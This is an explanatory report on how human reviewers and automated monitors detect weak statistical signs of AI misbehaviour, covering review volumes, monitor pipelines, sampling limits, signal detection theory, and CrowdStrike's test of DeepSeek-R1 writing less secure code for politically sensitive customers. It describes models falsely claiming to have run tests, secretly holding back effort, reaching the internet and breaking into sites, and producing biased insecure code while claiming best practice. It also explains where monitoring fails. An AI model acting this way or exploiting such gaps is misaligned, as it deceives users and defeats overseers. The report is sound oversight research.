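# Human reviewers and weak statistical signals of AI misbehaviour

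## The review task and how weak signals are measured

Companies that build AI models keep records of what the models do and check some of them for misbehaviour, such as lying to a user, hiding a mistake or getting round a security control. The full record of one session, called a transcript, contains the prompts, the model's answers and any reasoning and tool use the company logged. A transcript can be very long when the model works as an agent, running commands and editing files by itself to carry out a long task. In human review, one person usually reads one transcript and decides whether it shows any misbehaviour.

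Reading a handful of transcripts is not enough to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. A model might do something dangerous once in a million sessions, or write slightly worse code for one kind of customer. Evidence of such behaviour is a weak signal, meaning that it amounts to little in any one transcript and becomes clear only when someone compares or counts many. Psychologists, statisticians and radiologists have long studied whether people notice weak signals in other material, and which counts, tests and displays help when they don't. Few experiments have studied people reading large sets of AI transcripts, so much of the evidence comes from similar tasks.

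### How many transcripts people read

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the fullest public figures. It describes a review process in which language models do nearly all the reading. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possible misbehaviour, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read 0.0001% of them or less. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the trajectories (step-by-step records) of internal coding agents were escalated for review.

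Pistillo and colleagues calculated these percentages from the companies' own disclosures. For Anthropic, they combined a flag rate published by The Anthropic Institute in 2026 with the count of human reads in the company's August 2026 risk report. For OpenAI, they used a March 2026 company article on how it monitors its internal coding agents. Both percentages are tiny, but they aren't comparable enough to rank the companies. Anthropic's figure covers transcripts that people read, and only on its most-used internal platform, while OpenAI's covers escalations.

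According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in February 2026 a supervising model checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, a third tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. By August there were ten times as many flags, but people were reading only two and a half times as many transcripts, so the share of flagged transcripts they read fell from one in 500 to one in 2,000. Wider monitoring probably accounts for part of the growth in flags.

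The companies have tested the start of this chain much more than the end. Anthropic tried its supervising model on several small sets of staged attacks, and it caught 91% of the 187 attacks in the largest set. The company did not test the filter behind it then. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the August document, says that in a later test of the filters, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the true alarms. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers at the end perform.

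### Four kinds of weak signal

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an AI system's mistakes by checking its outputs alone, because this does not show how often the mistakes happen or what patterns they form. A weak signal can take four forms, each of which causes a different problem for reviewers.

A rare act may be obvious to anyone who reads the transcript and still go unnoticed, because that transcript is one among millions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) describes an extreme case. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases where a model had reached the open internet when it should not have. An automated sweep flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, which people reading 50 a week would have needed about 3,500 years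 to finish. Anthropic found four models that had reached the open internet. One incident happened in January but came to light only in August.

A small correlation between bad behaviour and a feature of the prompt is harder to see, even when bad transcripts are common. Suppose a model cuts corners somewhat more often when the user mentions a deadline. A reviewer may find several transcripts where this happens and report each one as a separate bug, without noticing the covariation, which is the tendency of two things to occur together more or less often than they would by chance.

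Evidence can also be spread over many poor cues. A cue is an observable feature that imperfectly predicts something the reviewer cannot see directly. If a model were secretly holding back effort, its transcripts might contain slightly fewer tests, slightly vaguer notes and slightly earlier stops, all of which appear in honest transcripts nearly as often. Each cue is almost useless alone, but together, with sensible weights, they may be quite informative. To combine them, a person would have to keep all of them in mind at once and weigh each by its cue validity, which is how strongly it is related to what it is meant to predict.

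When a rate rises slowly, no single day looks wrong. Reviewers will not notice an increase from two flattering answers in a hundred in March to three in a hundred in June. Detecting it requires a record of the March count and statistical tests designed for rates that change over time.

Anthropic concedes a similar point in its February report. It expects follow-up investigations to catch blatant misalignment, but warns that they may miss subtler forms "where there isn't a smoking gun". A rare act usually leaves conclusive evidence for anyone who reads the right transcript, but the other three kinds may leave none.

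### A thousand transcripts in one table

An invented example makes the measures concrete. A company has 1,000 transcripts from a coding agent. In 200 of them the user's prompt mentions a deadline. In 20 of the 1,000 the agent claims to have run tests that it never ran. The base rate of false claims, meaning their share of all transcripts, is therefore 2%. A contingency table sorts the transcripts by both features at once:

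| | False claim | No false claim | Total | Rate of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in prompt | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |
| No deadline | 10 | 790 | 800 | 1.25% |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

The last column gives the conditional rates of false claims with and without a deadline. The simplest measure of covariation is the difference between them, here 3.75 percentage points. Dividing one rate by the other shows that false claims are four times as common under a deadline.

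The correlation for two yes/no variables is phi. With the four inner cells labelled a and b in the top row and c and d in the row below, the formula is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For this table the top of the fraction is 10 × 790 − 190 × 10 = 6,000 and the bottom is 56,000, so phi is about 0.11. That looks very small on a scale from −1 to 1, even though false claims are four times as common with a deadline, because false claims are much rarer than deadlines. Even if all 20 false claims had come from deadline prompts, phi would reach only 0.29, since 180 deadline transcripts would still be clean. When misbehaviour is rare, a large and important effect can have a small phi, so it helps to look at the two rates as well.

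A fifth of all prompts mention a deadline, so if deadlines made no difference, about four of the 20 false claims should fall among those prompts. If the 20 were assigned to prompts at random, ten or more would fall there about once in 400 tries. The link is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but deadlines may not be the cause, because prompts that mention them may also ask for harder work.

Now consider a reviewer who gets only the 20 bad transcripts, as someone investigating false claims naturally might. Ten of the 20 mention a deadline, compared with only 190 of the 980 clean transcripts. A reviewer who has no reason to look at the clean transcripts would miss this difference, and might reasonably conclude from the even split among the bad ones that deadlines are irrelevant.

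### What a sample of 50 can miss

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all transcripts and a person reads n of them at random, each transcript has a probability of 1 − p of not containing the behaviour. The chance that none of the n contains it is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a week's reading of 50 transcripts, along with the number of transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance.

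| Base rate | Chance that 50 transcripts contain no instance | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 29,956 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who reads 50 transcripts a week will see no cases in about 19 weeks out of 20, and would need more than a year to be fairly sure of seeing one. If there are 50 million transcripts a week, 50,000 of them will be cases. Real cases can be rarer still. thezvi counts 141,006 occasions on which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation, three of which involved break-ins at real websites. A random sample of 50 of those occasions would have had about a 99.9% chance of containing no break-in.

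The same formula also gives an upper limit on the base rate when a reviewer finds no instances in n random transcripts. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. Fifty transcripts with no instances are compatible with a behaviour that occurs in up to 6% of sessions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such transcripts.

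This assumes that the reader never misses an instance. If the reader recognises only four in five, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), or 7.5% after 50 clean transcripts.

Finding a link with deadlines is also harder than seeing one instance, because the reviewer has to compare two rates. A random 50 transcripts from the invented set would contain, on average, half a false claim from the group with deadlines and half from the group without. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a study would need about 330 transcripts from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 5% from 1.25% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a slow rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 transcripts from before the change and as many from after it. A reviewer who reads 50 transcripts a week can't plausibly reach those sample sizes by being more diligent, so either more people have to read or something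 else has to do the counting.

### When a monitor chooses what people read

The calculations above assume random samples, but the 50 transcripts that people read at Anthropic are not chosen at random. Monitors flag transcripts, filters reduce their number, and a summarising tool highlights the most worrying. This selection helps reviewers catch rare acts, because an hour of reading is likely to uncover more of them in flagged transcripts than in random ones, but it causes problems for measurement.

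Suppose a monitor checks the 1,000 transcripts in the invented example. It flags 16 of the 20 that contain false claims and, by mistake, 98 of the 980 that don't. A reviewer who reads all 114 flagged transcripts and judges each correctly will find that 14% contain a false claim, while the base rate is 2%. The reviewer can't work out the base rate from the flagged transcripts alone, because a much higher base rate could produce the same counts. If 80 transcripts contained false claims and the monitor caught only 16 of them, the reviewer could still have 16 bad transcripts and 98 clean ones. The other 64 bad ones would be among the 886 that nobody read, and the base rate would be 8%.

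Flags can distort a correlation too, and even reverse it. Suppose the monitor catches false claims equally well in both groups, eight of ten in each, but has a habit of suspecting any transcript that mentions a deadline. Of its 98 false alarms, 76 then fall on deadline transcripts and 22 on the others. The reviewer's table looks like this:

| Flagged transcripts only | False claim | No false claim | Total | Rate of false claims |
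|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in prompt | 8 | 76 | 84 | 10% |
| No deadline | 8 | 22 | 30 | 27% |
| Total | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% |

Phi is now about −0.22. Deadlines quadruple the rate of false claims in the full set, but among the flagged transcripts they seem to cut it by nearly two thirds, even though the reviewer has made no error in any single judgement. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and it can arise whenever both variables under study affect which cases get into the sample. The summarising and filtering steps after the first flag can produce it again.

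Random sampling distorts estimates less. Anthropic states, in the passages of the August report that thezvi reproduces, that one monitor covers a 25% subsample of the traffic in its scope and that some other traffic is sampled at 0.2%. Weighting can correct for known rates like these, by counting each transcript from the 25% sample as four and each from the 0.2% sample as 500. Flagged transcripts can't be weighted this way, because the chance of being flagged depends on a transcript's content in ways nobody knows exactly.

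The obvious fix is to send reviewers some unflagged transcripts as well. Even a small sample can expose a bad monitor. If the 886 unflagged transcripts contained 64 false claims, a random sample of 50 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. If they contained only four, the chance would be about 21%. One week of reading would therefore help considerably in distinguishing the two cases. At the base rates of serious misbehaviour, though, the calculations in the previous table apply again, and finding no cases in 50 transcripts would tell reviewers very little.

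### Sensitivity and criterion

So far we have assumed a nearly perfect human reviewer. Real reviewers sometimes miss bad transcripts and sometimes flag good ones. Counting these errors together hides whether a reviewer can't tell the transcripts apart or is reluctant to flag them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint stimuli, has separate measures for ability and reluctance. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer distinguishes cases with the signal from cases without it, regardless of how readily they flag. The criterion is how much evidence they require before flagging a case.

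Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each read all 1,000 transcripts. Ana reports 16 of the 20 false claims and wrongly reports 98 clean transcripts, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. Ben reports 10 of the 20 and wrongly reports 17 clean transcripts, for rates of 50% and 1.7%. A manager would prefer Ana based on hit rate, but Ben based on the share of reports that are correct, which is 37% for him and 14% for her.

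The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime. The theory assumes that every transcript gives the reviewer some impression of badness, that these impressions follow a bell curve for clean transcripts and a second bell curve, shifted upwards, for bad ones, and that the reviewer reports whatever exceeds the criterion. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

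where z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. For Ana that is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.1. For Ben it is 0 − (−2.1), again 2.1. They are equally good at telling false claims from honest ones. The criterion, minus half the sum of the same two z values, is 0.2 for Ana and 1.1 for Ben, so Ben simply waits for more evidence.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An instruction or a change in incentives may shift Ben's criterion, but raising either reviewer's sensitivity takes better information or better tools. A criterion can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. Anthropic considers its employees' checks of agents' commands weak, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and people stop being careful. Rarity is known to have this effect in other search tasks.

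Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to analyse human oversight of AI in these terms. They argue that laws and ethical guidelines call for effective oversight, which requires people to reliably detect errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory applies directly to inaccuracy because each alarm can be scored against a correct answer. For unfairness, someone must first choose a standard that separates hits from false alarms. If an agent makes more false claims when customers mention deadlines, and one group of customers mentions them more often than another, a reviewer who wants equal rates of false claims for all customers would call the agent unfair to that group. A reviewer who asks only that identical prompts get identical treatment might not. These two reviewers could disagree about every case even if they had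 the same sensitivity and the same criterion.

Langer and colleagues also group the factors that affect detection into those related to the task, the system and the person. In transcript review, these might be the time allowed per transcript, the layout of the log and the reviewer's training. Their framework helps researchers ask about these factors, but experiments are needed to measure how much each one affects detection.

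Pistillo and colleagues propose a test in which companies plant flaws in their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both monitors and people. They add that the results would probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test. Signal detection theory suggests that the test must also count false alarms on clean work, because a miss rate alone mixes sensitivity with criterion, and a team that reported every transcript would score perfectly.

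A test with planted backdoors would still measure only how well reviewers detect things visible in one transcript. To measure how well they detect a weak signal, the test must ask them to judge whole batches. An experimenter could prepare many batches of 1,000 transcripts. In half of the batches, half of the false claims would come from deadline prompts. In the rest, deadlines would make no difference, and only a fifth of the false claims would come from deadline prompts. The reviewer would say whether each batch shows a link between deadlines and false claims. With 20 false claims per batch, a reviewer who counts all of them and answers yes whenever seven or more come from deadline prompts will be right about 93% of the time. A reviewer who reads a random 50 transcripts from each batch, makes no mistakes and uses the best possible rule will be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50%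 for guessing.

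## Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 when prompts name sensitive topics

DeepSeek-R1 is an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether it writes less secure code when the prompt mentions something the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Stefan Stein described the experiment in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). With a plain prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained code with a flaw that an attacker could exploit. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did.

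### How CrowdStrike ran and scored the test

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It kept the wording of each task fixed and varied only the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. The plain version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The other versions added a kind of customer ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("run by Uyghurs"), or both, for a total of 121 configurations including the plain one. R1 answered every task five times under each configuration, giving 250 answers per configuration and 30,250 in total. The Tibet figure of 27.2% is therefore 68 answers out of 250, and the baseline of 19% is 47 or 48.

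A language model acting as judge rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person then scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Errors that affect both groups equally make the difference between them look smaller. For example, a judge that flagged 91% of vulnerable answers and wrongly flagged 9% of secure ones would turn a true gap of 10 points into 8.2. Uneven errors are more worrying, because a judge that marked code more harshly whenever a comment in it mentioned Tibet could produce a gap by itself. The 85 human scores, spread over 121 configurations, are too few to rule this out.

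The 19% means little outside this experiment, because such rates depend heavily on the tasks and the scoring. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 29.2% for working code from four open-weight models, and in *CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic code, the rates for seven models ran from 56% to 89%. Only a comparison between answers to the same tasks, scored by the same judge, can show whether naming Tibet in the prompt affects the rate.

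### What one answer can reveal

In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 to write PHP code that processes PayPal payments. With the plain prompt, R1 wrote a secure version. When the prompt said the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. It also insisted that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

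A competent reader could find those flaws, although *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) notes that developers generally have trouble identifying security problems. Finding the flaws would not reveal the link with Tibet. R1 writes vulnerable code 19% of the time when given the plain prompt, so about 48 of the 68 vulnerable Tibet answers would be expected without any mention of Tibet, and nothing distinguishes the other 20. Suppose a reader sees one answer without its prompt, and the prompt is equally likely to have been the plain one or the one mentioning Tibet. Finding a vulnerability raises the probability that the prompt mentioned Tibet from 50% to only 59%. A reader who always makes the best guess will be right 54% of the time.

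Striking pairs of answers also prove little. If mentioning Tibet made no difference and every answer had a 19% chance of being vulnerable, an experimenter who paired 250 answers to prompts that mention Tibet with 250 answers to prompts that don't would still expect about 38 pairs like the PayPal example, where only the answer to the Tibet prompt is vulnerable.

With equal groups, the two rates give a phi coefficient of about 0.10, far below what people usually notice unaided. Someone who read 25 answers of each kind and scored them all perfectly would still have about a three in ten chance of finding no more vulnerable code in the 25 Tibet answers than in the other 25.

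R1's refusals are much easier to see, because anyone who read the transcript of one would know that something odd had happened. R1 declined to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail in its reasoning.

### Is the Tibet result more than chance?

The number of answers needed to compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, depends mostly on the gap between them:

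n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, where power is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 19% and 27.2%, the formula gives about 410 answers per group. CrowdStrike had 250 per group, which gives a power of about 59%.

A standard test of 68 out of 250 against the baseline gives a p-value of about 0.03. If naming Tibet in the prompt made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 3% of the time. On its own, this result would be significant at the usual 5% level.

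But CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the plain prompt. At the 5% level, about six of them should look significant even if none has an effect. This problem of multiple comparisons is worst when researchers run many tests and then put the most striking result in the headline. If every configuration had a true rate of 22%, for example, chance alone would typically spread the observed rates from about 15% to about 29%, a range that includes both of CrowdStrike's figures.

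The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A single configuration needs a p-value below about 0.0004 to pass, and the p-value for Tibet is about 70 times too large. A configuration would have needed a rate of about 33% to pass. Detecting the reported gap at this stricter threshold, with 80% power, would take about 1,000 answers per group.

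In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare, 2025), Uren suspected that CrowdStrike might be "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". CrowdStrike gave a rate for Tibet combined with an industrial control system, but none for Tibet in other settings, or for Taiwan or Hong Kong. Uren assumed that the unreported results were less bad. If CrowdStrike had chosen this configuration before looking at any results, the p-value of 0.03 wouldn't need correction, but nothing in its account suggests that it did. CrowdStrike says that several modifiers, including mentions of the Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't say which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

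The plain prompt may also be the wrong baseline. The Washington Post reported some of the results in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the article at length. According to the Post, 22.8% of answers for industrial control systems had flaws, apparently with no place or group named. That would be 57 out of 250. Measured from there, Tibet adds only about half of the original gap:

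| Compared with an industrial control system in Tibet (27.2%) | Gap | Phi | p-value before correction | Answers per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (19%) | 8.2 points | 0.10 | 0.03 | 410 |
| Industrial control system, no place named (22.8%) | 4.4 points | 0.05 | 0.26 | 1,500 |

These p-values treat the 250 answers as independent, but the answers come from only 50 tasks. Some tasks probably lead to insecure code nearly every time and others hardly ever, so five answers to one task carry less information than one answer to each of five tasks. But both groups contain the same tasks, which cancels out differences in difficulty. The proper method is to calculate the gap for each task and test whether the 50 gaps average to zero. CrowdStrike hasn't published rates by task, so we assume that half of the variation among answers comes from the task. If mentioning Tibet raised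 the rate equally on every task, the p-value against the plain prompt would fall to about 0.002. If the effect varied a lot between tasks, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, it would rise to about 0.1. Neither is below the Bonferroni threshold, though the first would be if outcomes depended more heavily on the task.

One result probably does survive the correction. The Post reported flaws in 42.1% of answers when the prompt said the Islamic State would run the industrial control system. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, and 42.1% can't be a share of 250 answers, so CrowdStrike presumably left out the refusals. Even with only 100 answers remaining, the difference from the plain prompt would be large enough. But refusals affect which answers are in the sample, much as a monitor's flags do. If R1 refused less often on the tasks where it tends to write insecure code,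 the rate of flaws among its remaining answers would rise even if naming the group had no effect on the code.

CrowdStrike could settle much of this with data it already has. Judging by its list of modifiers, 12 configurations mention Tibet and another 12 have the same customers but no place or group. Pooling each set would give 3,000 answers per side. Ignoring the fact that tasks repeat, that is enough to detect a gap of about four percentage points, even after correcting for testing all eight places and groups. This would test the general claim far better than any single configuration.

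### Attempts to repeat it

A post by gersonkroiz, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes a failed replication. gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, with an AI judge scoring from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference. They also saw none when they asked the judge yes/no questions about particular flaws, or when they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that detects insecure code with fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

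These null results are weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. If the true rates matched CrowdStrike's, a test with 100 answers per group would have had a 28% chance of finding a significant difference, and one with 282 about a 64% chance. In the first test, 85% of the code was vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. If mentioning Tibet multiplied the odds of a vulnerability by as much as in CrowdStrike's figures, the rate would rise from 85% to 90%, and a test with 100 answers per group would detect that about one time in five. gersonkroiz also warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no security background.

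*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American consulting and technology firm Booz Allen, used a very similar design on newer models. When the system prompt mentioned a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder but by only 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But it scored only 1,016 runs across five models and 27 phrases, an average of seven or eight for each combination, and gave no p-values or margins of error. A change of 5% could easily be noise. The increases are also puzzling, because the most secure code in CrowdStrike's test was for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

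*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports a stricter test of Qwen3-Coder by the company Hirundo. Hirundo had the model build the same web service 190 times for each named customer, then attacked every working copy with real exploits. Services for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Testing with real exploits avoids relying on a judge that might be biased. However, Hirundo sells modified versions of such models, the test covered only one task, and a result for Qwen3-Coder can't confirm one for R1.

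### Why the model might do this

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain its results, but thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and this association may have made its code less secure. CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in unrelated ones.

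The Post's article offered three other possibilities: sabotage under government orders, poorer training code from places like Tibet, or a model that singles out rebels for worse code without being instructed to. The Islamic State figure fits a general association with bad things better than it fits orders from Beijing, because plenty of text from outside China also condemns the group. A commenter on Slashdot proposed that an irrelevant phrase distracts the model and uses up its reasoning. If so, harmless phrases should also make the code worse.

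Evidence about censorship points to the later stages of training, but not conclusively. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1. The researchers had chosen the prompts for their effect on R1, however, which explains part of the difference. Hirundo reports that the security gaps in Qwen3-Coder disappeared after it removed the model's political alignment. This supports CrowdStrike's idea more directly, but it would be more convincing if an equally large change on an unrelated subject had left the gaps in place.

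### Matched prompts and ordinary traffic

CrowdStrike sends the model prompts that are identical except for one phrase, so a difference in the code's security that is too large for chance must come from that phrase. Records of ordinary use can't establish this. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined the security of code from real ChatGPT conversations, which is the right way to learn what users actually receive. But if such records showed worse code for organisations concerned with Tibet, the reason might be that these were small charities asking for help with old websites. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for the security of AI-written code, makes the same kind of comparison as CrowdStrike by subtracting, for each task, the rate of secure answers without extra context from the rate with it.

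Matched tests also avoid the problem of rarity, because an experimenter can make half of the prompts mention Tibet. If only one prompt in 10,000 mentioned Tibet, an analyst would need about 2.3 million transcripts to find the roughly 230 Tibet cases required for 80% power, even with all the others available for comparison. Phi in that traffic would be about 0.002, although the two rates would be the same as in the experiment.

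Adding "based in Tibet" makes a prompt longer and more specific as well as political, and small changes of wording might affect the code's security for reasons unrelated to politics. *The Language of Security* (2026) tests the effect of wording by deleting one grammatical part of a prompt at a time. Booz Allen included harmless customers, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club, for comparison. A difference in security between code for Tibet and code for several places of no political interest would be much better evidence of political bias than a difference between prompts that name Tibet and prompts that name no place.

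Someone also has to think of a phrase before they can test it. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it concentrated on political biases partly because they were easy to anticipate. If R1 wrote worse code for dentists, none of the 121 configurations would have revealed it, and someone would have to notice the pattern in ordinary transcripts.

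## Judging correlation from pairs of numbers and files of cases

To notice an unexpected pattern in ordinary transcripts, a reviewer has to see a correlation without being told where to look. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied an easier version of this task, in which people look at two columns of numbers or a stack of short case records and judge how strongly two things go together. None of the experiments below used AI transcripts. Their participants had far less to read and could tell immediately what each case showed, so transcript reviewers would probably do worse.

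### Ten pairs of numbers

Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982), in *Informal covariation assessment*, studied how well laypeople judge covariation in data they have no prior beliefs about. They used drawings and tones as well as pairs of numbers. *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables* (Well, Boyce and colleagues, 1988) describes the version with numbers. Participants briefly studied ten pairs, decided whether the relationship was positive or negative, and marked its strength on a 100-point scale from "no relationship" to "perfect relationship".

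People had difficulty recognising positive relationships when the correlation was below about 0.6 to 0.7, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Difficulties in assessing variance, covariance, and correlation*. They consistently rated relationships as positive only above 0.85. On average, the ratings roughly followed this curve:

rating = 100 × (1 − √(1 − r²))

The curve starts almost flat, rising to 2 points at a correlation of 0.2, 8 at 0.4 and 20 at 0.6. It doesn't reach the middle of the scale until r is about 0.87. In the invented set of 1,000 transcripts, the link between deadlines and false claims has a phi of 0.11 and would get less than one point.

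Low ratings aren't necessarily mistakes. The formula also gives the percentage by which knowing one number reduces the typical error in predicting the other. At a correlation of 0.6 the reduction is 20%, so a rating of 20 is a good answer if the question is how much one number helps in guessing the other. Well and colleagues point out that r isn't the only correct standard. Ten pairs are also weak evidence, because a correlation must then reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, which is close to where people began to recognise relationships. It would have been reasonable to doubt that a correlation of 0.5 in ten pairs meant anything.

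But this can't explain how much people disagreed. When the correlation was 0.6, a quarter of the ratings were below −21, so these participants saw a clear negative relationship in data with a fairly strong positive one. These ratings also pulled down the averages, so the smooth curve hides a lot of disagreement.

Well and colleagues ran their own experiment with more data. They showed 40 students 60 pairs of numbers for each of three companies. The pairs gave employees' commuting distances and work efficiency, and the correlations for the three companies were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The students rated only the strength of each relationship. In 60 pairs, a correlation of 0.6 is far too large to be due to chance. Yet the 20 students who only looked at the pairs gave it an average rating of 33, compared with 30 for the correlation of 0.1 and 57 for 0.9. Of all 40 students, 15 rated a weaker correlation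 at least as highly as a stronger one.

### Symptoms and diagnoses on cards

Reviewers of transcripts mostly deal with features that are either present or absent. In an experiment by Smedslund (1963), student nurses were given packs of 100 cards. Each card had one letter for a patient's symptom and another for the diagnosis. The instructions, quoted in Beyth-Marom's *Perception of correlation reexamined* (1982), were to look through the pack once, concentrating on symptom A and diagnosis F, and form an impression of whether A was useful in diagnosing F.

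*"The Concept of Correlation in Adults" Comes of Age* (2020) reports that nearly all participants in Smedslund's first experiment said the symptom went with the disease, although the symptom was equally common in patients with and without the disease. Smedslund concluded that adults with no statistical training have no adequate concept of correlation and rely on the number of cases in which both things are present. People did no better in a second experiment where they could consult the full list of cases, so poor memory was not the whole explanation.

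Later experiments found a similar preference. *Judgment of Covariation* (Mata, 2016) reports that when people were asked how important each kind of case was, they ranked joint presence first, the two kinds of mixed case next, and joint absence last.

McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, give an example that shows how this can mislead:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total | Recovery rate |
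|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 15 | 5 | 20 | 75% |
| Not treated | 9 | 3 | 12 | 75% |

The recovery rate was three quarters both with and without the treatment, so phi is zero. The treatment can still seem to work, because the 15 people who had it and recovered are the largest group.

Mata describes four methods people use to judge such tables. The simplest is to check whether joint presence is the most common kind of case. A second compares joint presence with cases where only the first event occurred. A third adds joint presence to joint absence and compares the total with the mixed cases. Only the fourth, which compares the two conditional rates, is always right. Here is what each would conclude from the treatment example, from the 1,000 invented transcripts, and from a version of those transcripts in which deadlines make no difference:

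| Method | Treatment and recovery (no link) | Deadlines and false claims (positive link) | Deadlines and false claims (no link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is joint presence the largest group? | Yes, 15: link | No, 10: no link | No, 4: no link |
| Joint presence against first event alone | 15 to 5: positive link | 10 to 190: negative link | 4 to 196: negative link |
| Joint presence plus joint absence against mixed cases | 18 to 14: positive link | 800 to 200: positive link | 788 to 212: positive link |
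| Conditional rates | 75% and 75%: no link | 5% and 1.25%: positive link | 2% and 2%: no link |

When misbehaviour is rare, the first two methods miss the link. The third finds one whether or not it exists, because hundreds of clean transcripts without a deadline outweigh everything else. *A rule analysis of judgments of covariation between events* (Shaklee and Tucker, 1980) found that the third method was the most common. It gives the right answer in the middle column, but for the wrong reason. Mata warns of the same flaw in some early studies, which credited people with good reasoning on problems that a much cruder method would also have solved.

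Beyth-Marom argues in the nurses' defence that they may have been doing what they were told, because asking whether A is a useful symptom of F directs attention to patients who have both. Wording does affect accuracy. When Shaklee and Tucker asked directly how likely an event was under each of two conditions, 42% of participants compared the rates correctly, against 23% with a vaguer question. These participants had the counts in front of them in a table, which makes the task easier.

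People also misunderstand the word "relationship". Beyth-Marom asked 273 volunteers what a "strong relationship" between two variables means, and only about one in eight chose the correct interpretation. When the variables were a symptom and a disease, about a third chose a very narrow interpretation, such as that many animals had both. Fewer than 6% did so when the variables were an animal's skin colour, light or dark, and the temperature of its territory, high or low. Misbehaviour, like a disease, is either present or absent, so a manager would do better to ask reviewers whether false claims are more common with a deadline than without one, rather than whether false claims and deadlines are related.

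### A few cases held in memory

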